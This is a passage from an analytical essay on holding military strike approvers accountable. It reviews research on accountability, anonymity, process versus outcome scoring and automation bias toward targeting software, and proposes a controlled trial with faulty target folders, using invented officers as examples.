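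Two coders scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant a one-sided view, and a 3 meant the writer saw more than one side. People who expected no follow-up averaged 1.56, and those who expected to face a partner of unknown views averaged 2.05. People who knew their partner's politics scored only slightly higher than those who expected no follow-up (1.66 for a liberal partner and 1.76 for a conservative one). They also shifted their stated positions towards the partner's.

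Other participants had to state their positions before writing down their thoughts. Expecting a conversation made their thinking simpler. The average complexity score was 1.64 among those who expected no conversation and between 1.32 and 1.47 in the groups that expected one. People in those groups were apparently collecting reasons why they had been right.

The accountable participants also signed their names, but only after stating their positions. Those who thought first had therefore finished writing before they signed, using a number they chose themselves and understood to be untraceable. The signature came too late to explain their more complex thoughts. The prospect of being questioned by a stranger seems to have made the difference.

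Even the best group's average was low, and political questions have no correct answers, so more complex thinking isn't necessarily better. But Tetlock and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on tasks closer to an approver's. People who expected to justify their impression of someone paid more attention to evidence that arrived late and were more willing to revise a first impression. An approver who has decided that a warehouse is empty needs to be able to reconsider in the same way when an analyst reports two people inside. In another of these experiments, people who expected to justify themselves were less overconfident.

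### Lerner and Tetlock's conditions in a strike cell

In 1999 Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability and concluded that it prompts self-critical, effortful thought only in fairly specific circumstances. People have to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to an audience that meets all of these conditions:

- its views are unknown to them
- it is interested in accuracy
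- it is interested in how they reached the judgment more than in the result
- it is reasonably well informed
- it has a legitimate reason to ask

Otherwise, accountability may have no effect on a bias or may even strengthen it.

Suppose Colonel Marsh, the invented approver of the warehouse strike, answers to a commander who has made clear that the rockets must be gone by morning. Marsh knew in advance that the system would log the approval, which seems to satisfy the condition about timing. But analysts had worked on the target for nine days and the joint force commander had already put it on the approved list, so Marsh probably had an opinion before opening the folder. An officer who has approved ten similar strikes that week also has a reason not to doubt the eleventh, because the same doubt might apply to the other ten. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment in which decision-makers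 were most inclined to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

The condition about unknown views is almost bound to fail, because a commander's guidance exists to tell subordinates what the commander wants. The 1989 results suggest that Marsh would move towards the commander's position without thinking much harder. This could still help civilians if the commander cared about them. For example, the Reaper crews' policy of zero civilian casualties gave even a crew that only wanted to please its superiors a reason to refuse a doubtful shot.

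Commanders want accuracy, but by that they may mean only that the bomb hit the right building. A commander who learns of a strike through its results may also care little about how the approver reached the decision.

The commander does better on the last two conditions. Someone who has held the same post can tell a considered reason from a stock phrase, and officers accept that a superior may question them. They may resent questions from a lawyer or journalist who has never approved an attack, and may expect an outsider to miss a weak argument. But the commander, whom approvers respect most, is also the audience whose wishes they know best. A panel of experienced officers from another command might satisfy every condition if it picked files at random and included cancelled attacks. If it reviewed only strikes that had killed civilians, approvers could easily guess what it wanted to hear.

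In *An accountability account*, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) found 57 empirical studies of accountability in organisations published since 1998 and described the results as mixed. They also stressed that accountability works through what people believe, whatever the formal rules are.

*Do the Right Thing* comes a little closer to an operations centre because it studied working professionals, staff from several advertising agencies, in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could instead lead them to favour whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. Advertising is very different from targeting, but the pressure to give a superior an acceptable answer is presumably at least as strong in an army.

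### Loafing in a group

Identifiability seems to have a simpler effect on effort. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked people to clap and shout as loudly as they could, alone and in groups. Each person made less noise when they believed others were shouting too, and poor coordination could explain only part of the drop. The researchers called the rest *social loafing*.

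Two years later the same three psychologists tested whether identifiability would stop the loafing. In the first stage of *Identifiability as a Deterrent to Social Loafing* (1981), participants again put less effort into shouting when they thought they were in a group. The experimenters then led the same people to believe that each person's output could be measured even in a group, and the loafing disappeared. In a second experiment, people whose output was always identifiable worked hard throughout, while those whose output was never identifiable made little effort even when they shouted alone.

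An analyst or lawyer working on a planned strike may likewise leave the checking to someone else, so the shouting experiments support logging who did each part of the work.

However, these experiments measured volume, which depends almost entirely on effort. Identifiability might get Marsh to open the civilian-harm estimate, but whether Marsh would read it critically depends on conditions like those Lerner and Tetlock set out.

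### Hoods, name tags and electric shocks

Other researchers tested whether anonymity makes people more cruel. *Deindividuation* is the older theory that people lose their usual restraint when they act in a group and stop seeing themselves as individuals. In its best-known test, the American psychologist Philip Zimbardo had groups of four young women give what they thought were painful electric shocks to two other women. Half the participants wore concealing clothes and had numbers instead of names, while the experimenters addressed the other half by name. In *A Situationist Perspective on the Psychology of Evil*, Zimbardo (2004) recalled that the anonymous women delivered twice as much shock as the named women.

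Another of his results may matter more for targeting than the total. The identifiable women gave less shock over time to the victim who had seemed pleasant than to the one who had seemed unpleasant, while the anonymous women gave both victims more as the trials went on. Anonymity seems to have made the women less responsive to differences between the people they were hurting, and an approver's job is largely to notice such differences.

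But the result reversed when Zimbardo tried a similar experiment with Belgian soldiers. According to Vilanova, Beria and colleagues (2017), in *Deindividuation*, the identifiable soldiers gave longer shocks than the hooded ones. Zimbardo argued that soldiers normally wear uniforms and name tags, so wearing a hood alone in a cabin made them anxious and self-conscious. This explanation is plausible, but he offered it after seeing the data. The experiment is the only test on soldiers cited here, and its result counts against the theory.

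In 1979 Johnson and Downing dressed participants either in robes like those of the Ku Klux Klan or as nurses, and left some of each group anonymous. Huang and Li (2016) point out in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts* that the participants dressed as nurses gave weaker shocks than those in robes. Johnson and Downing concluded that anonymous people follow whatever cues the situation provides, whether those cues encourage cruelty or care.

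A 1998 meta-analysis by Postmes and Spears, which pooled the results of existing experiments, found little support for the older theory. Vilanova and colleagues report that anonymity within the group had only small and inconsistent effects on behaviour that broke norms. Anonymous people conformed more closely to the norms of the immediate situation, even where society at large would have disapproved, and did not generally lose their standards.

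Anonymity to outsiders did consistently make people behave worse. Militaries usually give this kind of anonymity to their approvers, whose colleagues still know who they are. The finding is therefore evidence against hiding names from everyone outside the command. It is weaker evidence against a coded register that a judge can open, because an officer who expects the judge to open it isn't really anonymous to outsiders.

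Huang and Li combined 13 articles on anonymity online and also found that it increased conformity to group norms, though the average effect was small, at 0.16. It was 0.22 in studies where participants knew of a rival group, as people at war always do, and 0.10 where there was none. The effect came mainly from people being unable to see one another. Using a code in a strike log is closer to withholding personal information, and Huang and Li had no evidence that this had a significant effect.

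Reicher, Spears and colleagues (2016), who helped develop this newer account, use it in *Disputing deindividuation* to argue that the remedy for bad group behaviour is to change the group's norms, not to individualise its members. If a targeting cell regards hesitation as weakness, adding names to its approvals may only make it clearer to the cell who hesitated. But a commander can change norms and record names at the same time, and a record of who cancels attacks might let an outsider discover that nobody in the cell ever does.

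### When somebody records the shocks

An experiment by Prentice-Dunn and Rogers (1982) tested something closer to an audit log than hoods. They had 48 male students give fake shocks to a stranger in what the students thought was a memory study. Some met the stranger beforehand and expected to meet him again. The researchers also told these students that they could monitor each student's shock levels, would write them down and would discuss them with that student at the end. The others never saw the stranger and were told that nobody would record the levels.

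The students who expected a record and a discussion gave weaker shocks. Prentice-Dunn and Rogers thought these students had simply considered the consequences, whereas deindividuation involves a loss of self-awareness. Their explanation fits the view that logging works as a deterrent.

The experiment combined the record with a meeting with the victim, and the prospect of that meeting may have mattered more than the notes. No approver expects to meet the people in the warehouse. Also, unlike giving a weaker shock in the experiment, refusing a strike is not always the kinder choice.

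### Disguised attackers in Northern Ireland

Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that attackers who hide their identities do more harm. Silke (2003), in *Deindividuation, anonymity and violence*, examined 500 violent attacks in Northern Ireland, 206 of them by people who wore disguises. The disguised attackers inflicted more serious injuries, attacked more people at the scene, vandalised more property and were more likely to threaten their victims afterwards.

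Disguises may have made these attackers less restrained, but people who plan a severe beating also have more reason to wear a mask. The same problem affects a study of 23 societies by the anthropologist John Watson, which Zimbardo cites. Of the 15 societies whose warriors changed their appearance before battle, 12 were among the most destructive towards their enemies, compared with one of the eight whose warriors did not. Changing their appearance may have made the warriors crueller, or societies that fought cruel wars may have been more likely to adopt the practice.

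Both studies concern people who committed violence in person and whose victims might have recognised them. An officer at a screen is hidden from the victims whether or not the log contains a name. If people show less restraint because their victims cannot identify them, named sign-off does not remove that cause.

### Signing at the top of the form

Some of the enthusiasm for signatures came from research on honesty. In a 1976 experiment by Diener and Wallbom, students took a timed test with no visible supervision. Of those who sat facing a mirror and heard a recording of their own voice, 7% kept working after time was up, compared with 71% of the others. A signature might work like the mirror, by directing people's attention to themselves before they act.

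Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) seemed to confirm this in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*. They reported that people were more honest on tax and insurance forms when they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top instead of the bottom. Government agencies adopted the idea, which cost almost nothing.

The finding did not replicate. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports no effect in five new experiments on the same idea, with 4,559 participants in all, or in a direct repeat of one of the original laboratory studies. The team included all five of the original researchers. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, after outside researchers found evidence that someone had fabricated the data in its insurance experiment.

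This failure is narrower than it may seem. The studies mainly compared two positions for a signature, and Mazar (2023) notes in *Living #100* that the direct replication had no control group. They also tested whether people would lie for money, whereas an approver is more likely to overlook something than to lie about it. A signature could conceivably help with one and not the other. Several laboratory studies have found that explicitly promising to be honest before a task reduces cheating. But anyone who cites the 2012 study as evidence that signing first makes people more careful is relying on a result its own authors could not reproduce.

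Militaries now have no good reason to expect that moving the name field from the bottom of the screen to the top would improve approvals much. Arkin's responsibility advisor partly uses this design, asking the operator for a name before the mission rules appear.

### Auditors who have to sign

Company audits offer the closest thing to a real-world test. Investors use audit reports to judge whether they can trust a company's accounts. A senior accountant, the engagement partner, leads the audit and, like an engagement authority, approves a file that other people have mostly prepared. When Britain began requiring partners to sign these reports personally, researchers could compare audits from before and after the change.

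Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found signs of better audits. Companies reported smaller abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that their ordinary business does not explain and that managers can use to flatter profits. Fewer companies met an earnings target, which managers can do by making such adjustments. Auditors also issued more qualified opinions, in which they state reservations about the accounts. Audit fees rose significantly, perhaps because partners did more work or charged for the extra personal risk.

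Other things were changing at the time, so Carcello and Li also matched the British companies with American and European ones. The results were generally consistent with an improvement due to the rule. But none of the measures shows directly whether an auditor was right, since a partner who fears blame might issue a qualified opinion on sound accounts.

The British result has not been consistently reproduced elsewhere. After the Netherlands introduced a similar requirement, several measures of audit quality did not change substantially. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, a study of the American rule, describes earlier findings from other countries as mixed.

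In 2009, the US regulator of company auditors considered requiring the partner's signature, but in 2015 it decided to require only that firms disclose the partner's name. *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality* criticises the regulator for making this choice with little theory or evidence. Cunningham and colleagues (2019) compared audits before and after the American rule, using several control groups, and found little sign of an immediate change in quality. Chan Li, who had co-written the British study, was also a co-author of this one.

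The difference could come from the signature, the two countries' existing rules or how hard partners were already working. American partners faced lawsuits and inspections before anyone published their names, so publication may have added little pressure. Naming an approver could likewise add little if the whole operations centre already knows who gave the order.

The British partners' clients and colleagues also knew who they were before the rule. The rule made the partners' names public, so investors could connect those names with later scandals. The most encouraging field evidence therefore supports publishing names, which militaries are least willing to do, and is much less informative about entering them in a classified log.

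### What would carry over to an approver

All of this evidence is indirect. The shock experiments used volunteers who mostly had no training, no enemy and no lawful reason to hurt anyone, whereas approvers work in a hierarchy and make the same kind of decision many times. The auditors are more like approvers in some respects, because they are trained professionals who sign for other people's work, but they have weeks to do it.

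People probably work harder when someone can measure their individual contribution, and think more critically when they expect informed questions from someone whose views they don't know. The case that recording names improves judgment by itself is much weaker. A force that adds individual logins and changes nothing else would probably see little improvement, and its personnel might conform more if the only person questioning them is a commander whose wishes they already know.

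### A trial with faulty target folders

A military could test this in an exercise. Serving officers qualified to approve attacks would each review 40 realistic target folders. Ten would contain a planted fault, such as a clinic missing from the map or a late report of people in a building counted as empty in the estimate. The other 30 would be sound, and in some a delay would endanger friendly troops. The organisers would assign the officers at random to four groups.

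| Group | How officers approve | Whom they expect to question them |
|---|---|---|
| A | Shared desk login | Nobody |
| B | Personal login | Nobody |
| C | Personal login | A commander who has asked for quick results |
| D | Personal login | Officers from another command, views unknown |

Comparing A with B would measure the effect of the name alone. Comparing B with C and D would show how much that effect depends on the audience. A fifth group could approve under codes that only the outside officers can match to names, which would test the compromise that some supporters of secrecy favour.

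The organisers would have to count both the faults officers missed and the sound targets they refused, because a group that refused every target would catch every fault. They could also check which pages each officer opened, and ask reviewers who don't know which group each officer was in to judge the written reasons.

A trial of moderate size would be enough. If officers on the shared login caught 60% of the faults, the organisers would need about 360 faulty folders per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. If each officer reviewed ten faulty folders, each group would need at least 36 officers, and perhaps twice as many, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar.

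Officers in an exercise know that nobody will die and that researchers are watching, so even group A might be unusually careful. A force that planned to introduce named approval anyway could follow up the exercise by introducing it at different desks in random order over a year. Software logs would show whether approvers at desks that had switched opened more estimates, answered more late messages and cancelled more attacks than those at desks still waiting. A year would also be long enough to see whether any improvement lasted beyond the first few weeks, once typing a name had become routine.

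## Whether approvers should be judged on process or on outcome

The organisers of that trial could mark every decision right or wrong because they had planted the faults themselves. After a real strike, reviewers first have to choose what to judge. They can assess how the approver made the decision, regardless of its result (*process accountability*), or assess only the result (*outcome accountability*).

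### Two strikes on two farmhouses

Suppose two officers, Colonel Reyes and Colonel Brandt, each approve a night attack on a farmhouse where a militia keeps mortars. Reyes reads the civilian-harm estimate, notices that the video behind it is two days old and orders another drone pass. A truck is parked outside, so Reyes waits forty minutes until it leaves. The analysts put the chance that any civilian is inside at 2%. But a family is sheltering in the cellar, where no sensor could have found them, and four people die.

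Brandt approves the other attack from the summary page in under a minute, without learning that a family of six usually sleeps in the house. The family is away at a wedding that night, and the bomb kills two militiamen.

A reviewer marking each officer out of 100 might produce these scores.

| Standard | Reyes | Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 90 | 20 |
| Outcome | 0 | 100 |
| Average of the two | 45 | 60 |

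Scoring by outcome punishes Reyes for bad luck and rewards Brandt for good luck. Scoring by process ranks them correctly, but it gives an excellent mark to Reyes's strike, which killed four civilians, and their relatives may find that grotesque. Averaging the two scores still puts Brandt, the careless officer, ahead. Different marks could reverse that ranking, but luck will sometimes outweigh care under any scheme that adds process and outcome scores together.

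Reviewers who know the result may also misjudge the process. In experiments that Baron and Hershey published in 1988, people rated the thinking behind medical decisions and gambles as worse when the outcome was bad, even though they knew everything the decision-maker had known. Someone reviewing Reyes's file may similarly conclude that any competent officer would have thought of the cellar.

An audit log adds another distortion, because it may miss a phone call in which Reyes asked who lived in the farmhouse but record that Brandt opened an estimate, even though Brandt never read it. It also records results unevenly, since images taken the next morning show a wrecked building but not the people under it. A reviewer who relies on the log will tend to judge recorded actions and visible damage, whichever standard the force has officially adopted.

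### The early experiments favoured process

Psychologists used to think the evidence clearly supported process accountability. In 1992 Simonson and Staw studied *escalation of commitment*, the tendency to put more resources into a failing course of action. People who had to answer for their decision strategy committed fewer resources than people who had to answer for the result. A command that has followed one man for weeks might similarly put more resources into pursuing him after evidence emerges that he is the wrong man. However, *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that process accountability needs time to reduce escalation, and an urgent strike may not allow that time.

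Four years later, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had people judge the attitudes of others. Those who expected to explain their method gave more accurate probability estimates than those who were held accountable for their accuracy. The researchers suggested that demanding results puts people under stress without telling them how to improve, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

Neither finding looks secure now. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's study. The replicators found no effect, first with materials as close to the originals as they could make them, then with more participants and stronger instructions. Sluga's *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral thesis on accountability, identifies two weaknesses in the Siegel-Jacobs and Yates experiment. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates offered the outcome group a prize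 for the five most accurate people, which may have encouraged risky guesses, and they excluded a comparatively large number of that group for failing a check on the instructions.

The benefit of process accountability also seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made predictions from several clues. In one task, they predicted a phone's popularity from its colour, size, shape and keyboard. When each feature added a fixed amount to the phone's popularity, people who had to justify their method predicted better than those judged on accuracy. This advantage disappeared when the features did not simply add up and it helped to compare each phone with remembered examples.

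An approver does both kinds of work. Estimating civilian harm from the weapon, the building and the time of day is fairly close to the simple version. Deciding whether a gathering is a militia meeting or a funeral probably depends more on comparing it with remembered cases, so asking the approver for reasons may help less.

Even the simple result may be modest. When Sluga repeated the phone experiment, the benefits of process accountability were about half as large, and the gain in accuracy was especially small when some of the features were irrelevant. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports an experiment in which 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were. One group had to explain 20 of its 250 practice judgments well enough for somebody else to reproduce them. This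 made people less confident in the judgments they explained, but no more or less accurate. Explaining didn't help in a second experiment with a simpler rule either. Everyone in the first experiment also earned money for accuracy, so its result suggests that explaining adds very little when people already want the right answer.

### Ten months of forecasts

The largest experiment on the question favoured outcome accountability. It ran from August 2014 to June 2015 in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. One of the competing research teams recruited 1,850 people, most highly educated, to give probabilities on up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They could update their forecasts until each question closed.

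All the forecasters took a 90-minute course on good forecasting practice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy, on process or on an equal mixture of the two. Half of the process score measured habits: how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they cited, news stories they opened and substantial comments they wrote. The researchers chose these habits because they had correlated with accuracy in earlier years. They told forecasters roughly how the score worked but not exactly what it counted, which would have made it harder to game. For the other half, an average of about 11 trained forecasters rated each written justification without seeing the author's probability. A military would struggle to produce as good a process score from a targeting log.

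The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. For a yes-or-no question, a 75% forecast for an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2.

| Standard | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Share of readings after which the reader changed a forecast |
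|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Combined | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

Averaging many people's forecasts cancels out some of their individual errors. Individual forecasters differed less than the averaged forecasts did. Those under process accountability had slightly worse Brier scores than those under outcome accountability, and a second measure of accuracy showed no clear difference. The two groups started level and separated on later questions, which suggests that people judged on accuracy learned more over time. Individuals under the combined standard did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone. Forecasters who answered to nobody scored worst as a group, at 0.41, but the researchers had recruited them separately and not trained them.

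In every group, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices were more accurate, but the group that the researchers rewarded for using them was the least accurate. Perhaps people who follow a practice to earn a reward keep following it after it stops working, when those who used it only because it worked would drop it.

Process accountability did help people share what they knew. Readers were more likely to change a forecast after reading a justification by someone under the process or combined standard. About 85% of all changes improved accuracy, and the average improvement was similar whichever standard the writer was under. In a targeting cell, where a commander relies on other people's analysis, better sharing of knowledge could matter more than the approver's own accuracy.

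The tournament suited outcome accountability unusually well because its questions had definite answers and people judged on accuracy got a new score about three times a month. An approver, by contrast, may never find out who was in the building.

### Mindless conformity and reckless deviation

In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) found that process accountability encouraged people in a prediction task to follow a rule when it no longer fit, while outcome accountability encouraged them to abandon a rule when it would have worked.

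Following procedure is dangerous when the procedure relies on outdated data, as it may have before the Minab school strike. An officer might also deviate from procedure, skipping the lawyer because their last five hunches were right. Judging approvers on outcome would encourage this officer until a strike went wrong.

In two further studies, group norms that focused people on themselves reduced the conformity caused by process accountability, while norms that focused them on others reduced the deviation caused by outcome accountability. Armies train people to think of the group, so conformity is probably the bigger danger for an officer judged on process.

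Laboratory studies may hide this danger. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that most experiments deliberately kept people from knowing which procedures their evaluators preferred. Not knowing evaluators' preferences is one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for careful thought, but a targeting cell has published doctrine and a checklist, which offer the kind of cover Hood described. The same chapter describes a field study in which managers wanted outcome accountability for people they distrusted, because they thought a good process was easier to fake. Arguments about how to judge approvers may also be partly about how far to trust the military.

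The intelligence analysts who help build target folders work mainly under a process standard. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) quotes a 2007 US directive that tells analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It also asks for judgments to be accurate, but only as far as the available information allows. Tetlock and Mellers warn that such standards can become rituals and that analysts may put their effort into looking rigorous. They think some outcome accountability would protect dissenters, whose unpopular forecasts sometimes turn out to be right.

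### Surgeons who turned patients away

Outcome scoring can also change which cases people accept. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, including rates for named surgeons. Both states adjusted these rates for how ill the patients had been. New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, and supporters attributed much of the fall to the programme.

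Some surgeons, however, became wary of the sickest patients. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors that Schneider and Epstein published in 1996, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for them. As with the surveys of defensive medicine, the doctors may have exaggerated. But in 2003 Dranove and colleagues compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere and found that, after publication, surgeons operated on healthier patients and sicker patients did worse.

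A surgeon's death rate doesn't include patients the surgeon turned away. Similarly, an approver judged on civilian deaths could keep a clean record by refusing every difficult strike, including one urgently requested by troops under fire in a town. The comparison is limited because the patient needs the operation, whereas the people in a targeted building are usually better off if the approver refuses.

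People can also manipulate the count. Tetlock and Mellers describe Heinz managers who received bonuses only if profits rose each year, and who timed shipments to make sure profits rose. A command judged on civilian deaths could make its record look better by classifying doubtful cases as fighters.

### Few strikes and missing deaths

An individual approver's results are weak evidence of how careful that person is. Suppose strikes approved by careful officers unexpectedly kill civilians 2% of the time, and those approved by careless officers do so 6% of the time. If each officer approves 20 unrelated strikes, 33% of the careful officers will have at least one such strike on their record, and 29% of the careless ones will have none. If only half of these civilian-killing strikes are discovered, 54% of the careless officers will appear to have a clean record.

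Even a correct count leaves the military benefit uncertain. An officer might approve killing a man who seems about to plant a bomb. If no bomb goes off, the attack may have prevented an explosion, or the man may have been a farmer. Tetlock and Mellers discuss the same difficulty in judging forecasts that policymakers act on. They also describe the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence, in which a forecaster claims to have exaggerated a threat because underestimating it would have been worse. An approver could defend the killing of a farmer in much the same way.

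Some counts are also incomplete. The Pentagon's 2025 figure omitted deaths in the boat strikes, so whoever approved those strikes would have received a perfect score if judged by it.

### The reasonable commander

The law mostly judges an attack by what the commander could reasonably have expected. In 1948 an American tribunal in Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose troops had devastated northern Norway as they retreated. He had expected Soviet forces to pursue them, but no major pursuit came. The judges acquitted him on that charge because the situation as it appeared to him at the time could have led him to honestly believe that the destruction was necessary.

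Later courts put more weight on what the commander should have concluded from the evidence. In 2003, ICTY judges trying a general who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. Lawyers often call this the *reasonable commander* standard. It is a process test because it judges a decision by the information available, not by the number of people who died. But finishing a checklist is not enough by itself to meet the standard, since an officer can complete every step without using the information reasonably.

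Reyes would probably pass this test. Brandt may have breached the duty to verify the target even though no civilian died, but a prosecutor would have little basis for a charge. Under Additional Protocol I, an unlawful attack is a grave breach only if it is wilful and causes death or serious injury. Brandt's case would therefore be a matter for military discipline, and probably only if someone reviewed the file without a death to prompt them.

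### Combining the two

The tournament is the best evidence that a combined standard can work, since forecasters under it were about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone and wrote more persuasive justifications. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock warn, however, that people with competing goals often neglect one or take too long to decide. The forecasters regularly received scores for both process and accuracy, but an approver who hears about missed targets every morning, and about dead civilians perhaps once a year, can easily conclude that missed targets matter more to the command.

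A force could use process and outcome for different purposes instead of averaging them. A panel from another command would mark randomly chosen approvals and refusals before learning their outcomes, and these marks would count towards the approver's career. A strike that killed civilians would still lead to an investigation and compensation for their families, whether or not the approver was at fault.

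The force could also use results to test its procedures. At the rates in the earlier example, 1,000 strikes would include about 20 that unexpectedly killed civilians if officers were careful and about 60 if they were careless, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Analysts could then identify which checks went with fewer civilian deaths, much as the tournament researchers chose which habits to reward. The senior commander who sets the procedures could reasonably answer for the overall rate, adjusted for how difficult the fighting was.

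This arrangement would treat Reyes fairly and might catch Brandt. It would only partly prevent mindless conformity, because an officer could still get good marks for following a bad procedure until someone saw the problem in the figures. The panel could help by giving credit to officers who depart from the procedure and explain why. The arrangement also depends on somebody looking for the dead. A commander who answers for the rate has a reason not to look hard, so people outside the command should do the counting.

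## Named approval when software proposes the targets

Colonel Reyes and Colonel Brandt, the fictional officers who approved the farmhouse strikes, relied on analysts they could have phoned with a question. In many real strikes, software now does part of the analysts' work. A *decision-support system* gathers data and proposes or ranks targets but leaves formal approval to a person, so the log still contains that person's name.

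A named approval means less if the approver merely passes on the software's answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it misses, without adequate checking. It is easier to study than the moral buffer Cummings described, because experimenters can deliberately have a machine give bad advice and count how many people notice.

### Students with a faulty aid

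Psychologists at the University of Illinois put 80 students at a simulated cockpit display and had them follow a moving target with a joystick, press a button at each waypoint on a map and watch four gauges. Half also had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map were always accurate.

In six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt when it should have. Skitka reported in *Automation*, a study for NASA, that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while those without it missed 0.18. In six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

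The students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84 for the others, because the aid was usually right. They trusted it less than its accuracy warranted, guessing that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

Good targeting software might similarly reduce a military's total number of mistakes while making approvers worse at catching the ones that remain. Catching those mistakes is the managerial reason for having a human approver.

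### Answering for accuracy or for speed

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce these errors. They told students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, but varied what the students had to justify. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. Answering for something narrower, such as response speed, did not have the same benefit. This is the flight-simulation experiment that Cummings cited in support of accountability.

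The case for named sign-off holds only if approvers expect questions about accuracy. If a commander asks every morning how many targets the desk has cleared, the approving officer is accountable for speed, even if the officer signs a form accepting full responsibility for the decision.

In an earlier study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had trained pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation had made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reported less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

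This could mean that feeling responsible makes people check the machine, or that conscientious pilots both check more and feel more responsible. In the second case, making pilots feel more responsible would not make them check more. The experimenters controlled which pilots were in the accountability condition, but not how accountable each pilot felt.

The students and the pilots may have differed because pilots already answer for every flight, so a researcher's questions added little. Similarly, publishing American audit partners' names seems to have added little pressure beyond the threat of lawsuits. Officers who approve attacks are probably more like the pilots. Typing a name is unlikely to change their behaviour much unless it makes them feel that the decision is theirs.

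### Cadets with an AI adviser

Software may weaken that feeling. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025), military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI support, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured caution. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases.

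The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. However, an indirect measure of agency, the sense of controlling one's actions, rose in the morally difficult cases. A cadet may therefore feel in control of an attack but less responsible for it. An officer could sign an approval and sincerely believe that the software shares the blame.

### Random advice about whom to kill

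*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily a machine could change people's minds. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

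| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Most first answers were correct, so a robot that disagreed at random was usually wrong when it disagreed. In the online experiment, when the robot disagreed, people were less accurate than if they had tossed a coin, even though it had told them it was fallible.

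Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people deliberate before they see a recommendation might reduce overtrust. It might, but most of these participants abandoned an answer they had already committed to.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much an approver would defer. Participants had only a brief memory to go on, whereas an officer can reopen the target folder. People who were more confident in their first answer were more likely to keep it. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. The researchers stressed that the task does not resemble real targeting and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

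*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decision-making, seems to point the other way. Participants often wrote that they distrusted a machine's moral judgment, and none who had the robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But people's own accounts of their trust are a poor guide to what they do, since Skitka's students underrated their aid and still obeyed it.

Neither Salatino's nor Holbrook's experiment varied whether people would have to justify following the advice. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, found surprisingly little research on the two together. The trial with faulty target folders could help fill this gap if software proposed all 40 targets and some officers expected to be asked why they had accepted its proposals.

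### Twenty seconds in Gaza

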